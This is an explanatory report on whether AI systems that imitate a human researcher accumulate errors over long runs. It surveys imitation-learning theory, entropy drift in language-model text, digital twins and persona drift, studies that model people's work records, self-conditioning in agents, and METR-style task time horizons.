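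The way out is to compare models on whole runs. A method called the ρ-estimator takes two models, works out the ratio x of the probabilities they give to a recorded run, and computes

τ(x) = (1 − √x) / (1 + √x).

Each run's score lies between −1 and 1, so no single run can dominate the total. When x is A's probability divided by B's, a negative score favors A. On the rare project, A scores almost 1, the worst possible result. But on 23 percent of projects, A gives the human's work 1.25 times the probability that B does, for a score of about −0.056. The average is about −0.013, so A wins. The ρ-estimator picks the model that does best against its strongest rival. That model's squared distance from the human is at most a constant times γ, plus a term that shrinks with more data, and this bound does not depend on T.

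This comparison is easy for two finished models but hard to extend to a search through all possible settings of a large network. The paper proves that even for a simple type of language model with fixed features, no efficient algorithm can come close to removing the dependence on T, if a standard assumption from cryptography holds. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can work out which bits of a string are being added up from examples labeled odd or even, when some of the labels are wrong. The proof does not rule out partial improvements, such as growth with the square root of T. For a vocabulary of two tokens, the paper gives an algorithm that learns in blocks of K tokens and reduces the factor from T to T/K, but its running time rises steeply with K.

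These are worst-case results, and real logs may be easier to imitate. Developers can also get some of the benefit with less computation by training several models on log loss and using the ρ-estimator only to choose among them. This reduces the chance of ending up with a bad model through bad luck, but it doesn't help if none of the training runs produces a good one.

### Why robots have a harder problem

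Errors can grow much faster when actions are continuous quantities, such as a steering angle or the force on a joint. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this can happen even in stable systems, where the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially. For any method that produces a simple, smooth imitator, there is some stable system where the imitator's error when acting alone for T steps is at least proportional to 1.05^T times the error achievable on demonstrations, up to a ceiling. 1.05^T is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

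Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system itself may be unstable, no method of learning from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in errors. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilize the other, and the demonstrations do not reveal which system the imitator is in. An imitator that did nothing would be safe in both, but it would not be copying the expert. One that copies well makes one of the two systems unstable, and tiny errors then grow exponentially. In a simulation of such a system, random actions caused larger errors at first than any of the trained imitators did, but did better in the end because their errors did not accumulate.

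These results don't contradict the guarantee for log loss, because that guarantee depends on matching the demonstrator exactly most of the time. A language model can do this, since it picks from a finite list of tokens. A robot that should turn its wheel by 3.1 degrees will turn it by 3.1002 or 3.0997. Even if the error is tiny, the robot departs from the demonstrator at the first step of every run. Rounding the angles would make exact matches possible, but the rounding errors could grow exponentially.

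Roboticists have ways to limit the build-up of errors. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that in stable systems, an imitator can avoid exponential error growth by planning several actions at a time and carrying them out without checking the results in between. In less stable systems, it helps to add random noise to the expert's actions while recording, so that the demonstrations show how the expert recovers. These exponential results matter little for an imitated researcher that works only through text, but they would matter more if it controlled laboratory equipment directly.

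### Does any model class contain a researcher?

An imitator almost certainly can't avoid the build-up entirely. Some of what a researcher writes, such as the prime factors of a number she made by multiplying them, is too hard for a model to predict exactly. Her next entry may also depend on a two-year-old result that no longer fits in the model's input, and she keeps learning as she works. The model is therefore misspecified, and the practical question is how large γ is.

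This is difficult to measure. A model's log loss on her writing combines its own errors with her unpredictability, and nobody knows how much she would vary if she wrote the same log again. γ covers a whole run, so it will probably also increase as projects get longer, and a model that is very close to her over an afternoon's work could be far from her over a year's.

Even a perfectly specified model would need enough demonstrations, and N counts complete runs, so a researcher's five-year log is a single demonstration of a five-year run. Engineers could cut it into 60 demonstrations of a month each, but the theorem requires demonstrations to be independent, and these would not be. They would also provide no evidence about runs longer than a month. Even if they were independent, and the researcher were perfectly predictable, choosing among a million candidates with 60 demonstrations would guarantee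 only that the chosen candidate departs from the researcher's behavior in no more than 31 percent of runs. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has so many possible settings that log M is about 11 billion, and the formula would then require tens of billions of demonstrations. Networks learn from far fewer examples than such counts suggest, but the theorem offers no practical assurance for a model of that size.

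Pooling the logs of many researchers would increase N, but complete project records are probably scarce. Pooling would also add to the variation the imitator has to learn, because the imitator would be copying a researcher drawn at random from the group.

The BeamRider result gives some reason for optimism, because one long demonstration can contain many examples of the same skill. A researcher may fix hundreds of bugs in one project, so an imitator could learn debugging well from a handful of complete logs. But she chooses the project's main question only once, so those logs contain only a handful of examples of that choice. The imitator would then be least reliable at the decisions with the largest effect on the rest of the project.

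## Does text written by language models drift away from human text?

Language models drift away from human text when they write at length and sample every token from their full probability distribution. Their text becomes harder to predict as it goes on, while human text stays about equally predictable throughout. In prose, large models drift almost as fast as small ones. Chatbots still write coherently because developers use sampling rules and extra training that make the output steadier but less like human writing. There is much less evidence on models that imitate one person, and the longest runs studied cover only a conversation or a hundred edits.

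### Entropy that rises with length

The entropy of a model's next-token probabilities, −Σ p log p, is low when one token is nearly certain and high when many are about equally likely. The exponential of the entropy is roughly the number of plausible next tokens. For a model that had learned human writing exactly, it would equal the model's perplexity, which is the exponential of its log loss on human text.

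Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, found that language models' own long texts were much less predictable to them than human text. GPT-2, which OpenAI released that year, had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own long texts. In effect, it chose among about 24 plausible words at each step when continuing human text and about 61 when continuing its own. For three other models, perplexity was between 23 and 66 percent higher on their own texts. By contrast, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found that many models' log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as a passage went on.

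Braverman and colleagues also proved how far the two figures could separate in the worst case. If D is the KL divergence per token between the human and a slightly smoothed version of the model, M the number of words in the vocabulary and T the length of the text, then

|log loss − entropy per token| ≤ √(2D(T + 1)) · (log M + log(1/D)/T).

Like the limit from Pinsker's inequality, this limit soon becomes too loose to rule anything out. If an imitator differs from the researcher by 0.001 nats per token, the limit passes log M, the highest possible entropy, after about 500 tokens.

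Cao and colleagues ranked passages from Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-14B by entropy. The passages with the highest entropy were strings of broken words and stray code, those with the lowest were repetitive or copied from the training data, and those in between read well. Entropy is therefore a good test for incoherence. It is a poor test for falsehood, because a log that builds on a misread result, entry after entry, in the researcher's normal style could have exactly the right entropy.

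### How much error accumulates

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, measured the growth of errors more directly. They had the smallest version of GPT-2 continue 20,000 openings of Wikipedia articles, each 50 tokens long, up to a total of 512 tokens. Nobody could ask the original authors how they would have continued GPT-2's text, so a copy of GPT-2 with further training on Wikipedia stood in for them. At each token, the researchers computed the KL divergence between the predictions of the two models. Their measure of accumulated error over l tokens is

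AccErr(l) = (total divergence over l tokens of generated text) / (average divergence per token on reference text).

AccErr(l) would equal l if errors did not accumulate, and l² in Ross and Bagnell's worst case. Arora and colleagues report that it grew almost quadratically.

With ordinary sampling, accumulation made the total error at 512 tokens 39 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, whereas in the worst case the error would be 512 times as high. The excess grew roughly in proportion to length, as in the worst case. If that continued, accumulation would double the total error at about 1,300 tokens.

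Perplexity predicted this drift poorly. It correlated at 0.9997 with the average error on reference text but at only 0.40 with the accumulated error per token, because developers calculate perplexity only on contexts that humans wrote. However, these correlations compare different text lengths for a single model, so they don't show whether a model with lower perplexity would drift less.

The rule for choosing the next token made a large difference:

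| Rule for choosing the next token | Excess error | Repetition of four-token phrases (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the most probable text, keeping five candidates | 70% | 0.81 |
| Always the most likely token | 61% | 0.90 |
| Sampling from the likeliest tokens that together make up 94% of the probability | 49% | 0.22 |
| Sampling from all tokens | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling from the 100 likeliest tokens | 35% | 0.17 |
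| Sampling with the probabilities made more even | 25% | 0.16 |
| Human text | – | 0.03 |

More randomness reduced the excess error, even though generated text was found to be too random already. These findings can both hold because text can fail from too little randomness or too much. When GPT-2 always chose the most likely token, it kept repeating one sentence about a naval blockade. With too much randomness, its text would have become incoherent. The measure probably detects repetition better than incoherence, since it counts only disagreement between two versions of GPT-2, and both may give similarly uncertain predictions for an incoherent passage.

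### Recovery from a bad start

An earlier experiment found much less harm. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, trained a network on Wikipedia articles and had it write 20 words after an opening taken either from a real article or from the network's own output. If errors build up, the network should do worse after its own openings, and the gap should widen as the openings get longer. On standard scores for quality and variety, the gap was about 1 percent or less, and it did not widen as the openings grew from 20 to 60 words. Openings of up to 100 words gave similar results. Human raters scored the continuations after real openings about 1 percent higher for quality and 3 percent higher for consistency.

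The researchers then shuffled the words in the real openings. The quality score of the next 20 words fell by 6 to 10 percent, but the loss shrank as the network kept writing. The researchers suggest that a network's own text is familiar enough to do little harm to what it writes next, and that this ability to recover keeps small errors from accumulating.

Text length explains part of the disagreement with Arora and colleagues. If the excess error grows in proportion to length, 39 percent at 512 tokens corresponds to about 5 percent at 60 tokens, which would be easy to miss. The two groups also measured different things. He and colleagues mostly tested whether the new words read like Wikipedia, and they acknowledge that a model that ignored its context completely would pass that test.

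One of their samples shows the limits of this kind of recovery. Given the first words of an article about an air force officer, the network continued from its own opening and recovered a good encyclopedia style, but it invented the facts, stating that he flew jets and Japanese Zero fighters just after the war. An imitated researcher could likewise return to normal log entries after a garbled one, yet repeat the misread result in every later entry.

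### Why larger models drift almost as fast

These early experiments used small networks, so larger models might not drift in the same way. Cao and colleagues tested this. They call a model q entropy calibrated if H(q) = L(q), where L(q) is its log loss on human text and H(q) is its log loss on its own text. The calibration error is H(q) − L(q), which is positive when the model's own text is too random and negative when it is too predictable.

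To predict how the error should change with more training, they built a simple mathematical model of how generated text goes wrong. The training data consist of m tokens, and the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. A larger α makes the probabilities fall faster, so there are fewer rare tokens. The language model generates text by drawing tokens from those in its training data. The text continues normally until the model draws a token that occurred only once in training. That token puts the model in an unfamiliar context, and the entropy is higher by a fixed amount C from then on.

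Let d be the probability of derailing at each step. After t steps, the text has derailed with a probability of about dt, so the expected entropy has risen by about dtC. Added up over n tokens, the excess is about

d·C·n(n − 1)/2.

This is the same quadratic growth as in the worst-case calculation for permanent errors, because the formula also assumes that a derailed text never recovers. If real models recover as well as He and colleagues suggest, the formula overstates the drift on long texts.

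The probability of derailing is the share of the training data made up of tokens that occurred only once. For large m, this share is proportional to

m^(1/α − 1).

With α = 1.5, the exponent is −1/3, and ten times as much data cuts d by a little more than half. With α close to 1, the exponent is close to 0 and extra data hardly reduces d, because it keeps bringing in new rare tokens. Modern models do not really derail at single unusual words, but Cao and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to ideas and facts, some of which will appear only once in the training data, however much of it there is.

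They tested the prediction on four families of open models (Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5), ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model received the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a short story or a solution to a programming problem, and wrote up to 1,024 more, with 5,000 examples of each kind. The value of α was 0.92 for Wikipedia, 1.11 for the stories and 1.5 for the programs. The table compares the predicted exponents with those the researchers measured by plotting calibration error against model size.

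| Text | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | +0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Programs | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The positive exponent for Wikipedia would mean that larger models drift more, but the derivation requires α to be above 1, so the prediction for Wikipedia is better read as no improvement with size.

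Entropy rose as the text went on in every model family. For prose, it rose at similar rates in large and small models, while for programs the larger models drifted less. With an exponent of −0.10, a tenfold reduction in calibration error requires ten billion times as much training data, which for a leading model is far more text than exists. The exponents measured on the newer families imply smaller increases. If model size and data grow together, −0.13 implies a factor of about 50 million for prose, and −0.35 a factor of about 700 for programs.

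The predictions matched the measurements, which is encouraging, but the comparison covered only three kinds of text. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families do better because their developers ended training on cleaner, less varied data, but only Pythia's training details are public. Even the largest of these models are small by late-2026 standards, so applying the result to today's leading models is an extrapolation.

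A researcher's log mixes code, where size helps, with prose, where it barely helps. The log probably also contains many things that occur only once, such as a new hypothesis or a new error message. A test of 1,024 tokens is also short, since a log that grows by 400 tokens a day reaches that length in about two and a half days.

### How chatbots stay coherent

Chatbot users rarely see text break down into garbled words, partly because the software seldom samples from the model's full probability distribution. It may keep only the k most likely tokens, or only the most likely tokens that together make up, for example, 95 percent of the probability. It may also lower the temperature, τ, below 1, which means raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. These methods remove rare tokens or make them rarer, so the text has fewer chances to break down.

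Discarding unlikely tokens raises a model's log loss on human text, because people do use rare words. Suppose a model is accurate, and at each step the software discards the least likely tokens, which together hold 5 percent of the probability. The human's next token is then among the discarded ones about one time in 20. The chance that this never happens in a human text of 1,000 tokens is about 5 in 10^23. The imitator would be unable to produce almost any page the researcher writes, and its KL divergence from her, D(p‖q), would be infinite.

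Lowering the temperature is gentler, but it also favors whatever is typical. If the researcher would take an unusual option in one case out of 100 and the obvious option in the other 99, a temperature of 0.8 cuts the unusual option to about one case in 300. That is an improvement when the unusual option is a misspelling, but it might also be an odd hypothesis that turns out to be right.

Cao and colleagues tried temperatures between 0.8 and 1 and found that each reduction lowered the entropy and raised the log loss. Entropy and log loss matched at a similar temperature for small and large models, as one would expect if the models drift at similar rates. This may be why people still use about as much truncation when sampling from large models as from small ones.

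Instruction tuning, which is further training on requests and good responses to them, had the same two effects in most of the models. In Qwen2.5, the effects were stronger in the larger models, and entropy became too low in the largest. The exception was Llama 3, where instruction tuning seemed to increase calibration error, but Cao and colleagues suspect a fault in how their software split text into tokens for that family.

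Current chatbots are weak evidence that a faithful imitator would stay stable, because their developers have stabilized them partly by moving them away from human writing. A team that wanted an imitator to be both stable and faithful would have to find a way to lower the entropy without raising the log loss.

In theory, this is possible. Braverman and colleagues showed that it is enough to raise the probability of each complete text to a suitable power and rescale. The rescaling, however, requires a sum over every possible text, which no computer could carry out. Cao and colleagues replaced it with an adjustment to one token at a time:

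new probability of token y ∝ q(y | context)^(1 + β) · exp(−β · F(context, y)).

F is the total entropy expected in the rest of the text if y comes next. When β is positive, the adjustment penalizes tokens in proportion to this expected entropy, so a rare word that leads to coherent text keeps more of its probability than one that leads to incoherent text. Ordinary temperature reduction cannot distinguish between the two. The procedure works backwards from the last position in the text, choosing a separate β for each position to minimize log loss on human text.

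The theorem states that the adjusted model's log loss is no higher than the original's, and that its entropy differs from its log loss by at most about 2δ per token, plus a small term for imperfect fitting. δ is the average error in predicting F. The proof assumes that some efficient algorithm can learn to predict F accurately from examples. This is plausible for neural networks, but nobody has yet tested how well they can learn to predict F.

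Cao and colleagues call the procedure impractical because it needs a separate predictor for each position and each possible token. A text of 1,024 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 would require about 51 million predictors, each trained on data from many complete sampled continuations. An approximation that needs less computation might work, but with a weaker guarantee. Even a perfect version would only match the average entropy, and the imitator could still misread its results.

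### Models of particular people

The drift studies compare models with human writers in general, but an AI imitating a researcher has to resemble one particular person. The largest body of evidence on how well models do this comes from surveys. In this field, a digital twin is a language model that is given a real person's answers to many questions and predicts her answers to others.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites high scores for two systems. One, by Park and colleagues, used interviews and surveys and reached 86 percent on a standard social survey. The other, a set of twins called Twin-2K-500, reached about 88 percent. Both scores are relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that, for the system by Park and colleagues, researchers ask each person the same questions again two weeks later and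 divide the twin's accuracy by how accurately the person reproduced their first answers. The Twin-2K-500 twins predicted 71.7 percent of answers correctly, so the people themselves must have reproduced about 82 percent of theirs.

This standard is fair because it does not count the person's own changes of mind as the twin's errors. But a twin can score well without capturing much about the individual. If 80 percent of people answer yes to a question, a model that always predicts yes is right 80 percent of the time but cannot identify who will say no. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested for this in 19 studies with 164 outcomes, using twins built from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. The average correlation between twins and their humans was only 0.20, and the twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model without any personal information.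 *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for personality questionnaires. Most models stayed close to the average person, and GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only to a limited extent.

An AI that imitates a researcher could have the same weakness. If it has learned what a typical researcher would do next, it may correctly predict most of a particular researcher's log entries and still miss the choices that set her apart.

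### Characters in long conversations

Survey twins answer one question at a time, so their errors have little chance to build up. Conversations are a better test. Persona drift is a model's gradual departure from the character it is supposed to play, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews evidence that it can be significant within eight rounds. One proposed cause is that the character description comes at the start of the text and loses influence as the conversation gets longer. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) likewise finds that replies increasingly return to the model's generic habits.

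This drift therefore has a direction, unlike the rise in entropy. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted the average for the topic and compared the final replies. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations started out similar to those of other models but ended in a separate region. For every model, the squared distance from its final replies to those of the nearest other model was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread of its own. The pattern remained when Ko and Geiping did not assign sides.

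Anthropic reported in 2025 that more than 90 percent of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. Two human researchers would be unlikely to follow this pattern so consistently.

How far a model drifts depends partly on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far models' internal activity moved from the helpful assistant that developers train them to be, using 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of several areas. The models drifted only slightly in conversations about coding or writing, but strongly in those about therapy or the nature of AI. Most of a researcher's work is closer to coding and writing, although an alignment researcher may write about AI systems and their self-awareness more than most.

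Measured drift is not always error. *SPASM* (2026) describes a method for measuring how much a simulated person's answers to the same questions about concerns, emotions and motivation change between before a conversation and during it. A real person who changed their mind during the conversation would also get a high score, so the scores mean little without a human comparison.

These results apply only partly to an imitated researcher. The characters mostly exist as a description in the model's input, while an imitator would have the researcher's habits in its weights, so those habits would not get further from the current text as the log grew. But engineers would probably start from a model already trained on trillions of tokens written by other people, and its generic habits might reappear whenever the log reached a situation that the researcher's records did not cover.

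### Records of people at work

No published study appears to have trained a model on one researcher's working record and then let it run for weeks. The two closest experiments each lack an essential part of this design.

Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, built a separate model for each of 20 people. They took a month of phone screenshots from each person, about 1,800 hours in all, and used another model to turn them into 360,000 short descriptions of actions. They trained each person's model on the first two weeks and tested it on the fourth week. The model received the last 16 actions, could search its notes on earlier ones, and predicted the next eight, or about two minutes of phone use.

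A language model scored the predictions from 0 to 1 for similarity to what the person did. Plain behaviour cloning averaged 0.21, while a general-purpose model given examples of the person's past actions, but no special training, averaged 0.27. The new method averaged 0.38, and about 17 percent of its predictions scored at least 0.5, the level at which most of the actions match. However, the new method used reinforcement learning to reward good predictions, so the resulting model is not strictly an imitator.

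The low figure does not prove that the models were poor, because people are unpredictable and Shaikh and colleagues did not measure how well anyone could have done. More importantly, every prediction started from the person's real record, and the models never had to continue from their own predictions for more than eight actions, so errors had little chance to compound.

In *ScholaWrite*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied researchers and let a model run on its own output. They recorded the keystrokes of ten computer science graduate students over four months as the students wrote five papers. Annotators labeled each of about 62,000 edits with one of 15 purposes, such as generating ideas or improving clarity. The team then trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on the pooled record, so the model imitated the group rather than any one person. The record covers only the writing of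 the papers, not the experiments behind them.

On single edits, the trained model's text was 98 percent similar, character by character, to the text the student produced, compared with 64 percent for the same model without this training. But most edits change only a small part of a document, so a model that changed nothing might have scored almost as well.

In the longer test, the model revised the abstract of a published paper 100 times. At each step it chose a purpose, edited the text and received the result as its next input. The training helped in one respect. The model pursued about ten of the 15 purposes in a run, compared with about seven without the training, and it switched between drafting and revising much as the students had.

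The text itself got worse. Only 16 of the trained model's 100 edits achieved their stated purpose, compared with 38 for the untrained version, and all three human judges favored the untrained version for fluency and coherence. In one run, the trained model had garbled a sentence of the abstract by step 51. By step 100, both versions were returning the previous step's text unchanged.

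## Do errors build up when AI agents work on long tasks?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running code, and read the results. Agents fail more often on longer tasks, partly because their own mistakes make further mistakes more likely. But their success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer than they would if agents failed at a constant rate. In a controlled experiment, earlier errors also did not affect models trained to reason before answering.

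### A long task with nothing to plan

A model can fail at a long task because it cannot work out what to do, or because it makes mistakes while doing it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated the second cause with a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge it needs (the dictionary), so any errors come from execution.

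The researchers tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even the best had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5 percent per turn to produce that result. Larger models lasted longer, although first-turn accuracy left them almost no room for improvement.

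The models could look up numbers, or add two numbers, almost perfectly over many turns when they didn't have to keep a running total. Their accuracy slowly declined when they had to add a given number to a running total, and was worse when they also had to look the number up. The main difficulty was therefore keeping track of something that changes, which a research project also requires.

Sinha and colleagues also turn LeCun's calculation around. Under the same assumptions, a model that gets each step right with probability p can complete this many steps with a success rate of s:

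H = ln(s) / ln(p).

At s = 50 percent, H is the half-life that Miranda calculated. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.5 percent would barely show on a short test, but it doubles H from about 69 steps to 138. Doubling H four times, starting from one step, requires accuracies of about 71, 84, 92 and 96 percent, so each doubling needs a smaller gain than the last. Sinha and colleagues conclude that progress can look slow on short tests while the length of feasible tasks grows exponentially.

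### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, but in the experiment it fell from turn to turn. It fell even though the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, whether or not that total was right. The cause was either the growing length of the input or the models' own past errors.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the invented answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, but the smaller models still did worse than on the first turn, so length alone reduced their accuracy somewhat. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell in all of these models, including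 the largest. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning.

They suggest it comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of wrong answers with more wrong answers. This is especially worrying for imitators. A researcher who finds three mistakes in last week's log may become more careful, but an imitator may treat them as evidence that the log's author is careless.

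Self-conditioning does not have to make errors grow without limit. Suppose the chance of an error at each step is ε plus c times the share of earlier steps that were wrong. If c is less than 1, the share of wrong steps settles at

ε / (1 − c).

With ε = 1 percent, this is 2 percent if c is 0.5 and 10 percent if c is 0.9. When c is below 1, the total number of errors still grows in proportion to the length of the run, but faster than it would without the effect. If c is 1 or more, the share of errors keeps rising. Nobody knows what c would be for research, and it probably differs between kinds of mistake, because a false explanation can affect the choice of every later experiment while a wrong total affects one number.

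Something similar happens in more realistic settings. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that another team had annotated, looking for agents that repeated or built on their earlier mistakes. They found this pattern in about 20 percent of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, 33 percent on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48 percent on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In one ALFWorld run, an early note left out which objects the agent had examined and what it had seen, and every later note left out the same details. In a WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results until success was impossible. These percentages are rough because the researchers judged the cases by hand, and it is often unclear which step went wrong first.

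### Why reasoning models held up

Developers use reinforcement learning to train thinking models to reason well in writing before each answer. The Qwen3 thinking models showed no self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

Ordinary models' accuracy still fell as the planted errors increased, even when they were asked to reason step by step. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for why the thinking models did better. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. Or they may have benefited because the software deletes their reasoning after each turn, so they approach every turn afresh. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

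If deleting old reasoning is what helps, engineers could do the same for an AI that imitates a researcher, without changing how they train it. If reinforcement learning is what helps, the imitator would have to learn the same resistance from examples of the researcher catching her own mistakes, and would otherwise lack it.

The task was also unusually forgiving. The dictionary and all the words stayed in the prompt, and the thinking models did not refer back to their previous answers in their written reasoning. In the misread-result example, by contrast, the raw scores are far back in the log or no longer in the model's input, so an imitator would have to look for them to notice the mistake.

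Telling models to check their own work helped much less. The researchers had them verify their last total, and recalculate it if necessary, before each new turn. Gemma models that reasoned step by step did better at first, but the checking used so much text that they reached their text limit sooner, and then their accuracy collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, partly because they made arithmetic errors while checking. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly. Giving the model only its most recent turns worked well on this particular task.

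A second test gave each model many words at once and measured how many it could add up in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, a model with 670 billion parameters, could add up no more than six. Among the leading thinking models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. The earlier worst-case examples used the same error rate, but the steps here are simple additions with a known right answer.

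### Time horizons and the half-life model

The best-known measurements of agents on longer work come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. Length means how long a human expert takes, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may be able to run for longer than two hours. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each is a single connected piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour problems would count as one-hour tasks.

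GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR (2026) had only estimates of how long a person would take on 26 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

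A horizon is one point on a curve, and the shape of the curve shows how errors accumulate. The simplest possibility is LeCun's assumption applied to working time, so that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute. If H is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is then

P(success) = 2^(−t/H),

and H is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so 50 percent becomes 25 percent and then about 6 percent. The horizon for 80 percent success is 0.32 times H, and the one for 99 percent is only about 0.0145 times H. An agent with a half-life of 12 hours could therefore be trusted to finish 99 percent of its tasks only if they took a person about ten minutes.

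The 2026 data don't fit a single half-life well. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, whereas at a constant failure rate, an agent that succeeded on 95 percent of two-minute tasks would succeed on only 46 percent of half-hour tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty did rise steadily with the logarithm of time, so going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is a much larger advance than going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes.

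OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for agents on the company's own research tasks, grouped by how long the work would take a person. The table compares these rates with what a constant failure rate would predict for tasks twice as long.

| Month in 2026 | 2–4 hours, measured | 4–8 hours, predicted | 4–8 hours, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 5% | 13% |
| October | 46% | 21% | 35% |

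In both months, agents did better on the longer tasks than the half-life model predicts. One reason may be that tasks differ in how likely agents are to fail at them. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have one of 16 hours. The average success rate would be about 50 percent on three-hour tasks and 39 percent on six-hour tasks, whereas a single half-life of three hours would give 25 percent on six-hour tasks. The failure rate could be constant within each task even though the average success rate falls more slowly than a single half-life would predict, because most successes on longer tasks come from the easier kind.

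METR's results for GPT-5 also suggest that tasks differ widely. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every task had the same half-life, GPT-5 would have succeeded six times out of six on at most 7 percent of these tasks, and failed six times out of six on at most 5 percent. So the results on many tasks depended mainly on whether the model could do them at all, and very little on accumulated bad luck.

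Human success rates also fall with task length. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, one commenter says that by Claude 4.5, AI models' success rates had come to fall about as gradually as those of METR's human testers, though the commenter calls the trend in these slopes noisy. Human performance is the more relevant comparison for an AI imitating a researcher, because the researcher would also fail more often at longer projects.

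*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, leaves open whether any general theory can predict reliability over long runs. It also reports that the software around a model, which manages its memory and handles failed actions, often limits how long a task the agent can complete more than the model does. The task length measured for a model with one set of software may therefore not hold with another.

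### Research is harder than the tests

An average success rate can hide large differences between kinds of work. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those that involved launching them, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A long project usually involves several kinds of work, and the kind agents do worst may determine whether the project succeeds.

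Ramez Naam, a critic of forecasts based on METR's chart, estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Extrapolating METR's trend would give a task length 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR's human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, while someone who knows the work well may take far less time.

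The shape of the curve also accounts for some of it. A METR-style curve drawn through OpenAI's two October figures crosses 50 percent success at about 2.2 hours and 80 percent at about 16 minutes. If the failure rate were constant, as the half-life model assumes, the same 50 percent point would put the 80 percent horizon at 43 minutes. Agents seem to do better than the half-life model on long tasks and worse on short ones, though two points are very little evidence for the shape of a curve.

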